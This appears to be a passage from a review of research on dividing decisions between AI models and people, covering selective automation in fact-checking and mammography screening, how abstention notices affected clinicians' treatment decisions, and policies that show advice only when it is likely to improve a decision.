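| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, probability shown | 74.1% | 83.0% |
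| Best mixed design | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still receive about one statement in seven, but the mixed design's advantage over full automation would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of the remaining statements lie near the edges of the 33% to 69% range, where people are only slightly more accurate than the model.

Even 0.4 points may be an overestimate. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a probability of 60% from Sol exactly as they responded to 60% from GPT-4o. But the participants in 2024 could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, which probably explains part of their advantage on uncertain statements. Sol could search too, so searching may not settle many of the statements that Sol still rates as uncertain. Sol's accuracy is also probably higher than the table suggests, because when the researchers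 checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. For checking simple factual claims like these, keeping people involved now adds little accuracy.

### Reading mammograms only when the model is certain

Breast screening needs a measure of success other than accuracy. Fewer than one examination in a hundred involves cancer, so a system that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues' method can use other objectives, such as penalizing a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm, but the designer then has to estimate a different V.

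In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, published in *Radiology* in 2025, Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands looked for the division of work between AI and radiologists that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women for further tests. They compared both outcomes with the results of ordinary Dutch screening, in which two radiologists read each examination.

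*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* describes a model that produces two numbers for each examination, a score from 1 to 100 for the probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. The researchers tried eight uncertainty measures, and the best was the entropy of the model's probability for the most suspicious region of the breast. Entropy is highest when a probability is 50% and falls to zero as it approaches 0% or 100%. If uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination, whatever its cancer score. Otherwise, whether the woman is recalled depends only on the cancer score.

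Verboom and colleagues set both thresholds on half of 41,469 examinations and tested them on the other half. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the model was certain about 38% of examinations, and radiologists would have read the remaining 62%. The strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9.

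This saving depended on the uncertainty measure. When the researchers ignored it and sent radiologists the examinations with the highest cancer scores, 91.1% still needed human reading to match the standard. When the model read every examination alone, at a setting that kept cancer detection the same, recalls more than doubled to 52.8 per 1,000. In the test half, the model would have confidently missed only one cancer that screening had found, a ductal carcinoma in situ, which is a cancer still confined to the milk ducts. The first radiologist had also called that mammogram normal.

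RSNA's account confirms that the test used past examinations, which a screening unit in Utrecht carried out between 2003 and 2018. Radiologists had read them with easy and hard cases mixed together, so the results can't show how they would read if the model had removed the examinations it was certain about. Removing those would hardly change the proportion of cancers, which was 8.6 per 1,000 in the uncertain group and 9.8 in the certain one, so it would avoid the lopsided mix that Pesenti and colleagues warned about. But the remaining examinations would be harder. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes where the model was uncertain, much as the fact-checkers seem to have done. If harder examinations take longer to read, cutting the number of examinations by 38% will save less than 38% of reading time.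 Verboom also told AJMC (2025), a health care journal, that the figures probably won't carry over directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each examination.

Other studies of dividing screening work by risk have found similar results. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. When a model sorted the examinations, screening found as many cancers as conventional reading did, with 11% fewer recalls and 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. But only two of the 13 studies were prospective, and radiologists still read every examination in both. The review's evidence for letting a model dismiss or recall women by itself therefore comes from simulations on past data.

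Thresholds may also need adjusting when a model moves to a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the system's threshold needed recalibration. A professional who makes every decision may notice that a model's scores have drifted. Under selective automation, nobody reviews the cases the model is confident about, so the hospital would need to audit a sample of them to catch errors caused by drift.

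### Do professionals behave like the fact-checkers?

The fact-checkers were laypeople with less than a minute per statement, so their mistakes might not be typical of specialists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest comparison, an experiment with professional radiologists. Seeing the model's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The researchers calculated that it would be best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the model alone, and few to a radiologist with the model's help. This is close to the fact-checking result, but a different kind of mistake led to it.

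The difference shows up in a simple formula for how people combine two sources of evidence. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

final log odds = b × model's log odds + c × log odds from own evidence

If the two sources are independent, and yes and no are equally common, both weights should be 1. By that standard, the fact-checkers gave slightly too little weight to the model (an estimated 0.8) and too much to their own evidence (1.6). The radiologists gave far too little weight to the model (an estimated 0.26) and about the right weight to their own evidence (0.87).

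Suppose the model estimates a probability of 80% and a person's own evidence alone suggests 30%. Weighting the two correctly gives 63%, so the answer should be yes. The fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' give 41%, so both would answer no. Automation would correct both mistakes, but the two groups would need different training. Telling radiologists how accurate the model is might help them, whereas the fact-checkers needed to learn how often their own research pointed to the wrong answer.

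The radiologists gave the model little weight, which seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. The settings differed, because ten correct suggestions in a row had already built up those readers' trust. People can also under-use advice on average and still follow it in some of the cases where it is wrong. But the conflict is a good reason to estimate V for the professionals who will use a system, instead of using a curve from another group.

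Professionals may also know things that the model doesn't. In the radiologist experiment, contextual information that the model lacked improved performance, and this information goes unused when a confident model decides a case alone. A radiologist and a model also look at the same image, so their evidence may be less independent than that of the fact-checkers and GPT-4o, although the radiologists treated their own evidence and the model's as independent. Close overlap would break the assumption that makes V convenient, and a hospital would have to test each design directly instead of predicting its accuracy from the curve.

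Rajpurkar, who took part in the radiologist experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI. Rajpurkar told RSNA that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence". The experiments support this description better than they support any particular division of work, because no radiologist in the experiments worked under the recommended division.

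### When a person must sign every decision

If a law or an employer requires a person to make every decision, the model's advice becomes valuable again. In the fact-checking experiment, people who checked everything were right on 68.9% of statements without the model's probabilities and 72.3% with them. The three-level signal did just as well, so the display can be simple. But every design in which people decided everything scored below the 73.3% that GPT-4o would have achieved alone. An organization gives up more accuracy by having people reconsider the model's confident answers as the model improves, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the estimated shortfall grows to 3.4 points (83.0% compared with 86.4%).

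A person might sign off on the model's confident predictions without reviewing them. They will be about as accurate as the model on those cases, but the decisions are in effect automated and issued under a person's name, which raises the question of who is responsible for the result.

Even when people make every decision, a model's confidence can save work by determining how much human attention each case gets. Between 2021 and 2022, the Swedish screening trial MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read each lower-risk examination and two read each high-risk one, which reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The system scored risk from 1 to 10 and showed radiologists its marks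 on the image only for scores of 8 or more. In early results that Sossavi and colleagues cite, 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.1 under double reading, and the AI group had slightly more recalls.

A screening program could also require a radiologist to sign off only on the model's recalls. In Verboom and colleagues' strategy, the model alone would have made 19% of the recalls, and Verboom thinks it may be more acceptable for radiologists to review those. This would add little work, about 4 or 5 examinations per 1,000 (19% of 23.6 recalls). AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* quotes a similar suggestion from her team, that the model work alone only on examinations with a low probability of cancer and high certainty. More than a third of women would still get a normal result that no radiologist had checked, although Verboom says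 most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

Some organizations may accept decisions that no person has signed off on but want a stricter standard than "better than a person". At a probability of 70%, Agarwal and colleagues' rule lets the model decide even though it will be wrong on 30% of such statements, because people would do slightly worse. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, limit the error rate among the answers that go out without review. Their method applies to systems in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it, and the first tries again if the score is too low. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers that passed. A statistical test then identifies the combinations of passing score and number of attempts whose error rate is demonstrably below the limit, and the organization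 uses the one that automates the most work.

To show with 95% confidence that a single combination has an error rate below 5%, experts would have to check 59 answers without finding a mistake, and they would have to check more to test several combinations at once. In Cho and Sun's test on questions about financial reports, the share of questions the system could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as experts judged more answers, so people would still have answered about three-quarters of them. About 1.2% of the answers released without review contained errors.

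## What happens when the model says it is withholding its view

Researchers often estimate the benefit of abstention without showing anyone an abstention notice. They collect the model's predictions and people's unaided answers on the same cases, then use the unaided answer wherever the model would have abstained. This assumes that people who are told that the model has withheld its prediction decide as they would have without a model.

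Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, made such an estimate for chest X-rays that might show acute respiratory distress syndrome, a life-threatening lung condition. The model was uncertain about 20.8% of the X-rays. Physicians reading without AI were right on 69.8% of these, and the model on 59.6%. Using the physicians' answers for the uncertain X-rays and the model's for the rest was 86.9% accurate, compared with 84.7% for the model alone and 80.8% for the physicians alone.

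In practice, though, the physicians would see only the X-rays the model classified as uncertain, and they would know why they were seeing them. If that lowered their accuracy on these X-rays by ten points, the advantage over the model alone would disappear.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption with photographs from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. Wind and heat also trigger the cameras, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. A model sorted the empty pictures from the rest and deferred to a person on about 1% of all pictures, those with scores in a range where it was less reliable than a person. The researchers estimated that this would cut human checking from about 302 hours a month to 3.

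The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 pictures, asking whether each one contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, but participants didn't know that. Each person saw 20 pictures with each of four messages, in a mixed order.

| Message | Example of the wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No information from the model | 58.4% |
| Notice only | "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
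| Prediction only | "AI model predicts no animal present" | about 56.5% |
| Both | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | about 59% |

The last two accuracies follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues reported. The model alone would have scored 50%, because they chose equal numbers of pictures that it had classified correctly and incorrectly.

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues believe that people took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They recommend recording how long people spend on each picture to help test this. Alternatively, people may have relaxed when there was no notice. They had seen it on other pictures, so its absence could have suggested that this one was easy for the model. The "neither" condition is therefore an imperfect stand-in for working without a model, especially since participants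 had already practiced on ten pictures with the model's help.

The uncertain predictions did harm because people and the model tended to get the same pictures wrong. Without a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. A correct prediction could help only with the third of answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while an incorrect one could spoil the half that would have been right. Compared with no message, correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points and incorrect ones lowered it by 8.7. In both cases, the prediction seems to have changed about one in six of the answers that would otherwise have conflicted with it, so people may have been no more willing to follow wrong predictions than right ones.

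The size of the harm also depends on how often the hidden predictions are wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of all the pictures on which it deferred, not 50%. If people responded the same way, showing those predictions would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 points. Showing them would help if the model were right more than about 63% of the time.

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) found a larger imbalance between the effects of right and wrong suggestions. Its 108 participants decided whether short phrases, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", came from a description of a laptop or a jacket. On ambiguous phrases, they were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% when the software abstained and 42% with wrong suggestions. More than half of those who received the wrong suggestions didn't think the software had influenced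 them. Every group used the software, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have scored 69% without it.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested more directly whether knowing about the deferral matters. Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as airplanes and bears. Two groups received pictures that a model had deferred to people, but only one group knew this. The informed group got 84.5% right and the uninformed group 83.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

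This result supports the usual assumption, but it doesn't contradict Bondi and colleagues. With 196 participants across three groups, the study was too small to rule out a gain of 3.5 points. The two studies also deferred different kinds of pictures. Hemmer and colleagues' model deferred those on which people were predicted to do better than the model. These were easy for people, since a third group scored only 67.1% on randomly chosen pictures, so participants had no reason to expect a hard picture when they learned that the model had deferred.

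### One withheld prediction among three

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption on a clinical task that requires several decisions about each patient. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have any combination of them or none. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with intravenous diuretics and COPD with steroids. The model gave each cause a separate score from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant that the cause was likely.

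The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each worked through nine written cases based on real patients, with the medical history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians saw no model scores for the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a version that replaced some scores with the notice "the model defers to you" and left the patient's other scores on the screen. This version withheld at least one score in three of the six cases and none in the other three.

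A real system has to estimate which predictions to withhold, usually from the model's confidence. Jabbour and colleagues instead used the known diagnoses, which at least four physicians had established from each patient's records. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions and made sure that about 11% of the 28 were correct, because no real system would choose only wrong ones. A poor abstention rule therefore can't explain any harm they found.

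To prevent misunderstanding, the survey also asked clinicians to confirm, before they saw any notices, that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. They could not continue until they chose this answer.

This table covers only treatment decisions where the model's prediction was marked to be withheld. A false negative means not giving a treatment the patient needed, and a false positive means giving one the patient did not need. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

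| | Clinicians alone | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| False negatives | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| False positives | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 12 points, and withholding those predictions recovered five of those points. The remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant. The researchers compared each version only with clinicians working alone, so they did not test whether the five-point recovery was significant.

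False positives returned to their original level, but false negatives stayed higher. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians omitted 31 when working alone and 42 when they saw the notice, about as many as when they saw wrong predictions. This increase was statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. The analysis accounts for repeated decisions by the same clinicians and on the same patients, so it can detect differences that the separate intervals don't show. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

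The effect on diagnoses was milder. Clinicians also rated how likely each cause was, and the accuracy of these ratings was the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. It was 63% without the model, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% with abstention, so accuracy recovered almost completely. But the mix of errors shifted in a similar direction. False negatives rose from 39% to 46% and false positives fell from 28% to 21%, though neither change was significant. Clinicians who saw the notice seem to have become less willing to diagnose the condition.

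Abstention did not appear to make clinicians less accurate when the model did show its prediction. On the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% for clinicians alone, 81% for those who saw every prediction and 83% for those whose model sometimes abstained. Weighting both sets by their share of the 135 predictions gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without the model, 75% with all its predictions and 77% with abstention. The abstaining model was therefore probably still better than no model, at least when the choice of which predictions to withhold was this accurate, but the overall average doesn't show the extra missed treatments.

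### Differences between clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues also compared clinicians by training and earlier experience. These comparisons were exploratory, and the groups were too small for formal tests, so the differences could be due to chance.

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, and by 10 points among physicians. Abstention recovered 13 of the 18 points but only 2 of the 10. With abstention, false negatives were still about ten points higher in both groups than without the model. Longer training may have protected physicians from some wrong advice, but it doesn't seem to have protected them from the effect of being told that the model was abstaining.

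Earlier use of decision support tools seemed to matter more. False negatives rose from 30% without the model to 43% with abstention among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. Experienced users may have learned not to read too much into a missing prediction. But they were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and any of these differences could explain the smaller increase. Because they started with a higher false negative rate, the two groups' rates differed less under abstention than the increases did.

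Clinicians also rated the difficulty of each case from 1 (not at all difficult) to 4 (very difficult). On cases that included a prediction to withhold, the average rating was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.11–1.23) without the model, 1.20 (1.13–1.28) with every prediction shown and 1.27 (1.20–1.35) with abstention. All three averages are surprisingly low for decisions that clinicians often got wrong. The increase with abstention is small, but it fits the idea that people take a notice as a sign of difficulty. If the notice also made clinicians concentrate harder, as Bondi and colleagues suggest, it didn't prevent the missed treatments.

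### Why clinicians may have undertreated

Jabbour and colleagues propose, as one explanation, that clinicians read the notice as a negative finding. A clinician who sees "the model defers to you" beside heart failure may think the model found no heart failure. Everyone had passed a check on what the notice meant, but people can choose the right answer from a list and still misread the notice a few cases later.

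They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to think something is more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows scores for pneumonia and COPD, the clinician may focus on those two and give too little thought to heart failure.

These explanations predict different patterns. If clinicians read the notice as "no", they should become less likely to treat the withheld condition, whatever the other scores are. If the displayed conditions draw attention away from the withheld one, the effect should be strongest when a displayed condition has a high score, because the clinician already has a plausible cause for the patient's breathlessness. Both could happen at once.

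The experiment can't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of seeing only some of the predictions, because clinicians in the abstention group always had both. Separating them would take at least two more groups, one that saw a blank space with no notice and one that saw the notice in place of all three scores.

Another doubt is that every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could account for some of the increase in false negatives. The false-negative rate was almost the same in both groups that used the model, at 41% and 42%, although one saw wrong predictions and the other saw notices, which adds to the doubt. But false positives did not rise in the abstention group, so these clinicians were not getting worse at everything. A group that did all nine cases without the model would have shown how much of the increase came from the order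 of the cases.

The study also used known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which limits how well its results apply to a real system. A rule based on confidence would show some confident mistakes and might hide many more correct predictions. The recovery in accuracy could therefore be smaller in practice, even if clinicians responded to the notice in the same way. Clinicians may also have been less careful than they would be on a ward, because they were answering an online survey and not treating patients.

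### Why the remaining predictions matter

When Bondi and colleagues hid the prediction for a picture, the participant had no other model output to consider. The notice applied to the whole task, so anyone who took it as a warning could respond only by looking harder at the picture.

A clinician in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment might have seen a score of 85 for pneumonia, a score of 10 for COPD, and a notice beside heart failure that the model was withholding its view. The pneumonia score seems to explain the patient's shortness of breath, so the clinician could stop looking for other causes, even though patients often have more than one. The notice is also easier to mistake for a third score because it appears beside two real ones. To treat it as a warning, the clinician would have to pay extra attention to the one condition for which the screen gives no information.

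This may be why the notice helped in one experiment and led to missed treatments in the other, but the two are hard to compare because one used laypeople and photographs and the other used clinicians and patient records. Bondi and colleagues also analyzed only overall accuracy, without separating missed animals from false alarms, so a gain in accuracy could have hidden any increased tendency to answer "no animal".

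A designer could avoid partial displays by withholding every prediction for a patient whenever one of them is unreliable. In Jabbour and colleagues' 45 cases, this would have hidden all the predictions for 23 patients, including 41 that were mostly right along with the 28 that were mostly wrong. Clinicians were about seven points more accurate on the reliable predictions when they could see them, so hiding so many would be a considerable loss.

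### Changing the wording and the training

The notice "The model defers to you" doesn't explain why the score is missing. A more explicit notice could say, "The model could not assess heart failure reliably. The patient may still have it." This might discourage clinicians from reading the notice as a "no", and it could correct for availability bias by bringing heart failure back to mind. But none of these experiments compared different wordings, so this is only a guess. Stressing the possibility of heart failure could also lead clinicians to treat patients who don't have it.

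Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that a medical system could recommend further tests when the evidence is inconclusive, such as an ultrasound of the heart for possible heart failure. This would give the clinician a next step, but the extra tests would add costs and delays if the system abstained often. Papenmeier and colleagues also plan to test notices that explain why the system abstained.

In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, participants did not rate software that abstained when uncertain as significantly less competent than software that always gave correct suggestions. The average ratings were 5.58 and 5.75, respectively, on a seven-point scale.

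Jabbour and colleagues think formal training might reduce undertreatment if it taught clinicians to keep considering conditions on which the model abstains. Practice cases with feedback would probably help more than a single question at the start, because clinicians could see that patients often had the condition in question. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest telling people that deferred cases may contain an unusual mix of answers.

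Abstention can also affect how people use the advice they do receive, and the effect may depend on how expert they think they are. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on all eight. For the others, it gave no advice on two decisions and displayed "No advice available". The instructions, refined with 360 other people, described this as a deliberate policy of advising only when the AI's input would be useful, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random.

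Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those whose AI had sometimes abstained accepted the advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated their cases as slightly harder.

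These results suggest that the same notice may be a relief to people who trust their own judgment but unwelcome to those who want help. People's accuracy before seeing advice did not predict how abstention affected them, so a hospital couldn't rely on test scores or job titles to decide who needs more explanation. The experiment measured whether people took later advice, not how well they decided when the AI gave none, so it can't show whether a carefully explained policy prevents the errors that Jabbour and colleagues found.

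## Advising only when the advice is likely to improve the decision

An abstention rule hides a prediction when the model is unsure, regardless of what the professional thinks. But a confident prediction adds nothing for someone who has already reached the same answer, and a less confident one may still help someone who is probably wrong. In the designs described here, the professional decides every case, and the system shows its advice only when it predicts that the advice will improve that decision.

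Advice shown in every case is often unnecessary or harmful. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed an experiment in which people estimated a risk, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. People's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases. They were more accurate in 36%, and seeing the algorithm's estimate made people do worse in about a third of those cases.

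### The rule

The rule uses the person's first answer, the model's prediction, the probability w that the first answer is wrong, and the probability a that the person would accept advice to change it. If a question has only two possible answers, advice can change the decision only when the model's prediction differs from the person's first answer, and exactly one of the two is then right. In that case, advice corrects an error with probability a × w and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability a × (1 − w).

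Let V be the value of correcting an error, C the cost of spoiling a right answer, and k the cost of the interruption, including the time a person spends weighing the advice. The system should advise when

a × w × V > a × (1 − w) × C + k

This rearranges the rule that Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) build into their method in *The Value of AI Advice*. The estimate of w must account for the disagreement, because a doctor who is right on 90% of all cases will be right less often on those where a good model disagrees.

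Suppose a doctor has decided that a patient doesn't have pneumonia, and the model predicts that the patient does. In similar disagreements, the doctor was wrong 80% of the time. The designer sets V = C = 1 and k = 0.1, so an interruption counts a tenth as much as an error. The table compares two doctors who differ only in how readily they accept advice.

| | Accepts 60% of advice | Accepts 10% of advice |
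|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from correcting an error | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Expected loss from spoiling a right answer | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Cost of the interruption | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Net benefit | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| What the system should do | Advise | Stay silent |

The model is equally accurate in both columns, but the second doctor would reject its advice so often that the interruption isn't worthwhile. A better model wouldn't change this, because the net benefit would be −0.01 even if the doctor were wrong in 95% of such disagreements. With these values, no advice is worth showing to someone who is less than 10% likely to accept it. People who under-use advice, as the fact-checkers did, therefore get the least help under this rule, and they can't discover that the advice is good if they aren't shown it.

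People may also accept right and wrong advice at different rates, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a separate acceptance rate for each. If the doctor accepted only 15% of right advice but 60% of wrong advice, corrections and new errors would cancel out (0.15 × 0.8 = 0.6 × 0.2), and the advice would only interrupt the doctor.

### Noti and Chen's experiment

Noti and Chen tested selective advice with 1,096 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants, including their age, race, alleged offense and record. Participants estimated the chance, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, that each defendant would miss a court date or get arrested again if released before trial. The cases were real, and courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew the outcomes. In the dataset the cases came from,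 29.8% of defendants had violated their release terms. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $3 for accuracy.

The advice was a risk estimate from an algorithm. A separate model, the advising policy, determined whether to show it based on the case, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first estimate. Noti and Chen trained this policy to predict whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the outcome than the person's, using 6,250 estimates that 250 people made without advice in an earlier experiment. The policy did not predict whether the person would accept the advice, and it included no penalty for interrupting them.

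The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 200 to 258 people. The linear score is 1 minus the distance between the final estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The quadratic score is 1 minus the square of that distance. An estimate of 40% for a defendant who complied gets a linear score of 0.6 and a quadratic score of 0.84.

| When participants saw advice | Share of cases with advice | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice adopted exactly |
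|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| At random | 25% | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| Always | 100% | 0.770 | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| When the learned policy chose | 37% | 0.781 | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| When the algorithm really was closer | 39% | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72.3% |

The learned policy beat constant advice by a statistically significant margin on both measures. Random advice did not beat constant advice on either, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases rather than from giving less advice. In 74.1% of cases, the learned policy was right about whether to advise. The last row, whose policy required knowing the outcomes, shows how much a better policy could still gain. The algorithm alone scored 0.801 on the quadratic measure and about 0.60 on the linear one, so people with the learned policy did better than the algorithm on one measure and worse on the other.

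Some of the improvement may come from the way Noti and Chen defined useful advice. When the participant's and the algorithm's estimates differ, the lower one is closer to the outcome for every defendant who complied, and most did. A policy that predicts which estimate will be closer can therefore do well by showing advice mainly when the algorithm's estimate is lower. The errors fit this explanation. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, participants with the learned policy wrongly rated 22.9% of compliant defendants as high risk, compared with 38.0% under constant advice, but they rated 51.4% of violators as low risk, compared with 41.8%. The linear score also favors low estimates when violations are uncommon. The quadratic score doesn't have this flaw, and on that measure the advantage over constant advice was only 0.011.

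### How people responded and what they learned

Participants who saw advice on only some cases were more than twice as likely to adopt the exact number recommended as those who always saw advice. The wording may be part of the reason. Under the learned policy, participants read that "your current prediction is likely to have high error" and saw a recommended new number, while those who always received advice saw only the algorithm's prediction. But participants who received advice at random saw no such warning, and they adopted 68.3% of it.

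Within the random group, people who received less advice were more likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suggest that people get used to frequent advice and value rare advice more. But the system gave no advice when a participant's estimate matched the algorithm's, so people whose estimates often matched received less advice and may have been more willing to accept it regardless of how rare it was.

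Participants never saw the outcomes, but they could learn from the algorithm's estimates. Their first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62.5% of cases under the learned policy, 58.0% under constant advice and 52.5% without advice. This share rose significantly during the session only under the learned policy and the perfect policy. As people improved, the learned policy gave less advice. There was weaker evidence that people became better at predicting real outcomes, and only the group with the perfect policy improved steadily on both measures.

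Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm, including its weaknesses. The algorithm never gave a risk of 0%. People without advice did so 10.5% of the time, and those answers were more accurate than their average answer. The share fell to about 2% under constant advice but was 11% under the learned policy.

The defendant's race also affected how people used constant advice. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than theirs, they moved further toward it for Black defendants than for white ones (35% of the way versus 27%). This difference disappeared under the learned policy, although every group's errors were still harsher on Black defendants overall. None of the participants were judges, who know more about such cases and whose decisions have real consequences.

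### Advice that people did not request

*Should I stay or should I show?* also tested selective advice on live participants, in two studies that compared a policy's choices with people's own. The policy estimates how often people get a case wrong with and without the advice and uses the difference as the value of showing it, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of whether they will accept the advice. If the system can advise on only a limited share of cases, it selects those with the highest estimated value and never those where the estimate is negative.

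The researchers first tested this on recorded answers from people judging whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always saw it. The policy reached about 81% when it could advise on up to 30% of emails. A simpler rule that showed advice on the most uncertain cases never did better than showing no advice, because advice doesn't necessarily help with difficult cases.

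In the live studies, 545 people each classified 20 emails or blurry photographs. Some saw advice when the policy chose to show it, and others requested it themselves. Both groups could receive advice on the same maximum number of items, either 6 or 14. With photographs, the policy's choices led to higher accuracy (80% compared with 77%). With emails, the two groups were about equal (82% and 83%).

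On the emails where the policy would have advised, people followed 96% of the advice they had requested but only 85% of the advice they hadn't. If everyone had followed the unrequested advice, accuracy would have been 85%. People may resent or distrust help they didn't ask for. Those who request advice are also probably unsure already, which would make them more willing to follow it, so the studies can't show how much of the gap comes from the lack of a request.

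### Learning how one expert takes advice

Noti and Chen used one policy for everyone, but the two doctors in the worked example needed different ones. In *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) propose measuring how readily each expert accepts advice in a practice session where mistakes do no harm. The expert decides each case, rates their confidence and then sees a model's advice. The system records whether the expert accepts advice that contradicts their first decision, and uses these responses to predict whether they will accept advice on new cases.

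Their method, TeamRules, then builds a set of if-then rules for advising that expert. A rule might predict heart disease in patients over 60 who have chest pain during exercise. The program starts with no rules, leaving every decision to the expert. It then repeatedly tries adding or removing rules to reduce the expected total penalty for errors and interruptions, giving more weight to advice the expert is likely to accept. The resulting rules concentrate on cases where this expert is often wrong and likely to accept advice, so a model that is less accurate overall can be the better advisor.

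The 2022 version gave advice only when the expert's predicted chance of accepting it was at least 50%. The 2024 version compares the expected loss from giving advice with the expected loss from withholding it, so when a correction would be valuable enough, it can give advice even if the expert is likely to reject it. It also predicts acceptance from the expert's confidence and the confidence displayed with the advice.

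No experts took part in either study's tests. In the 2022 paper, Wolczynski and colleagues simulated decision-makers assessing loan applications, assumed that the system knew exactly which advice they would accept, and set the cost of interruptions to zero. These are the error rates:

| Simulated decision-maker | Alone | With TeamRules | With advice on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice only where their own decisions are weak | 22.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
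| Usually accepts it in the right places | 22.9% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Accepts it only where their own decisions are strong | 22.0% | 22.0% | 41.2% |

For the last decision-maker, TeamRules gave no advice and so avoided the harm that constant advice caused. For someone who always knew when to accept advice, TeamRules did slightly worse than constant advice because it withheld some advice that would have helped.

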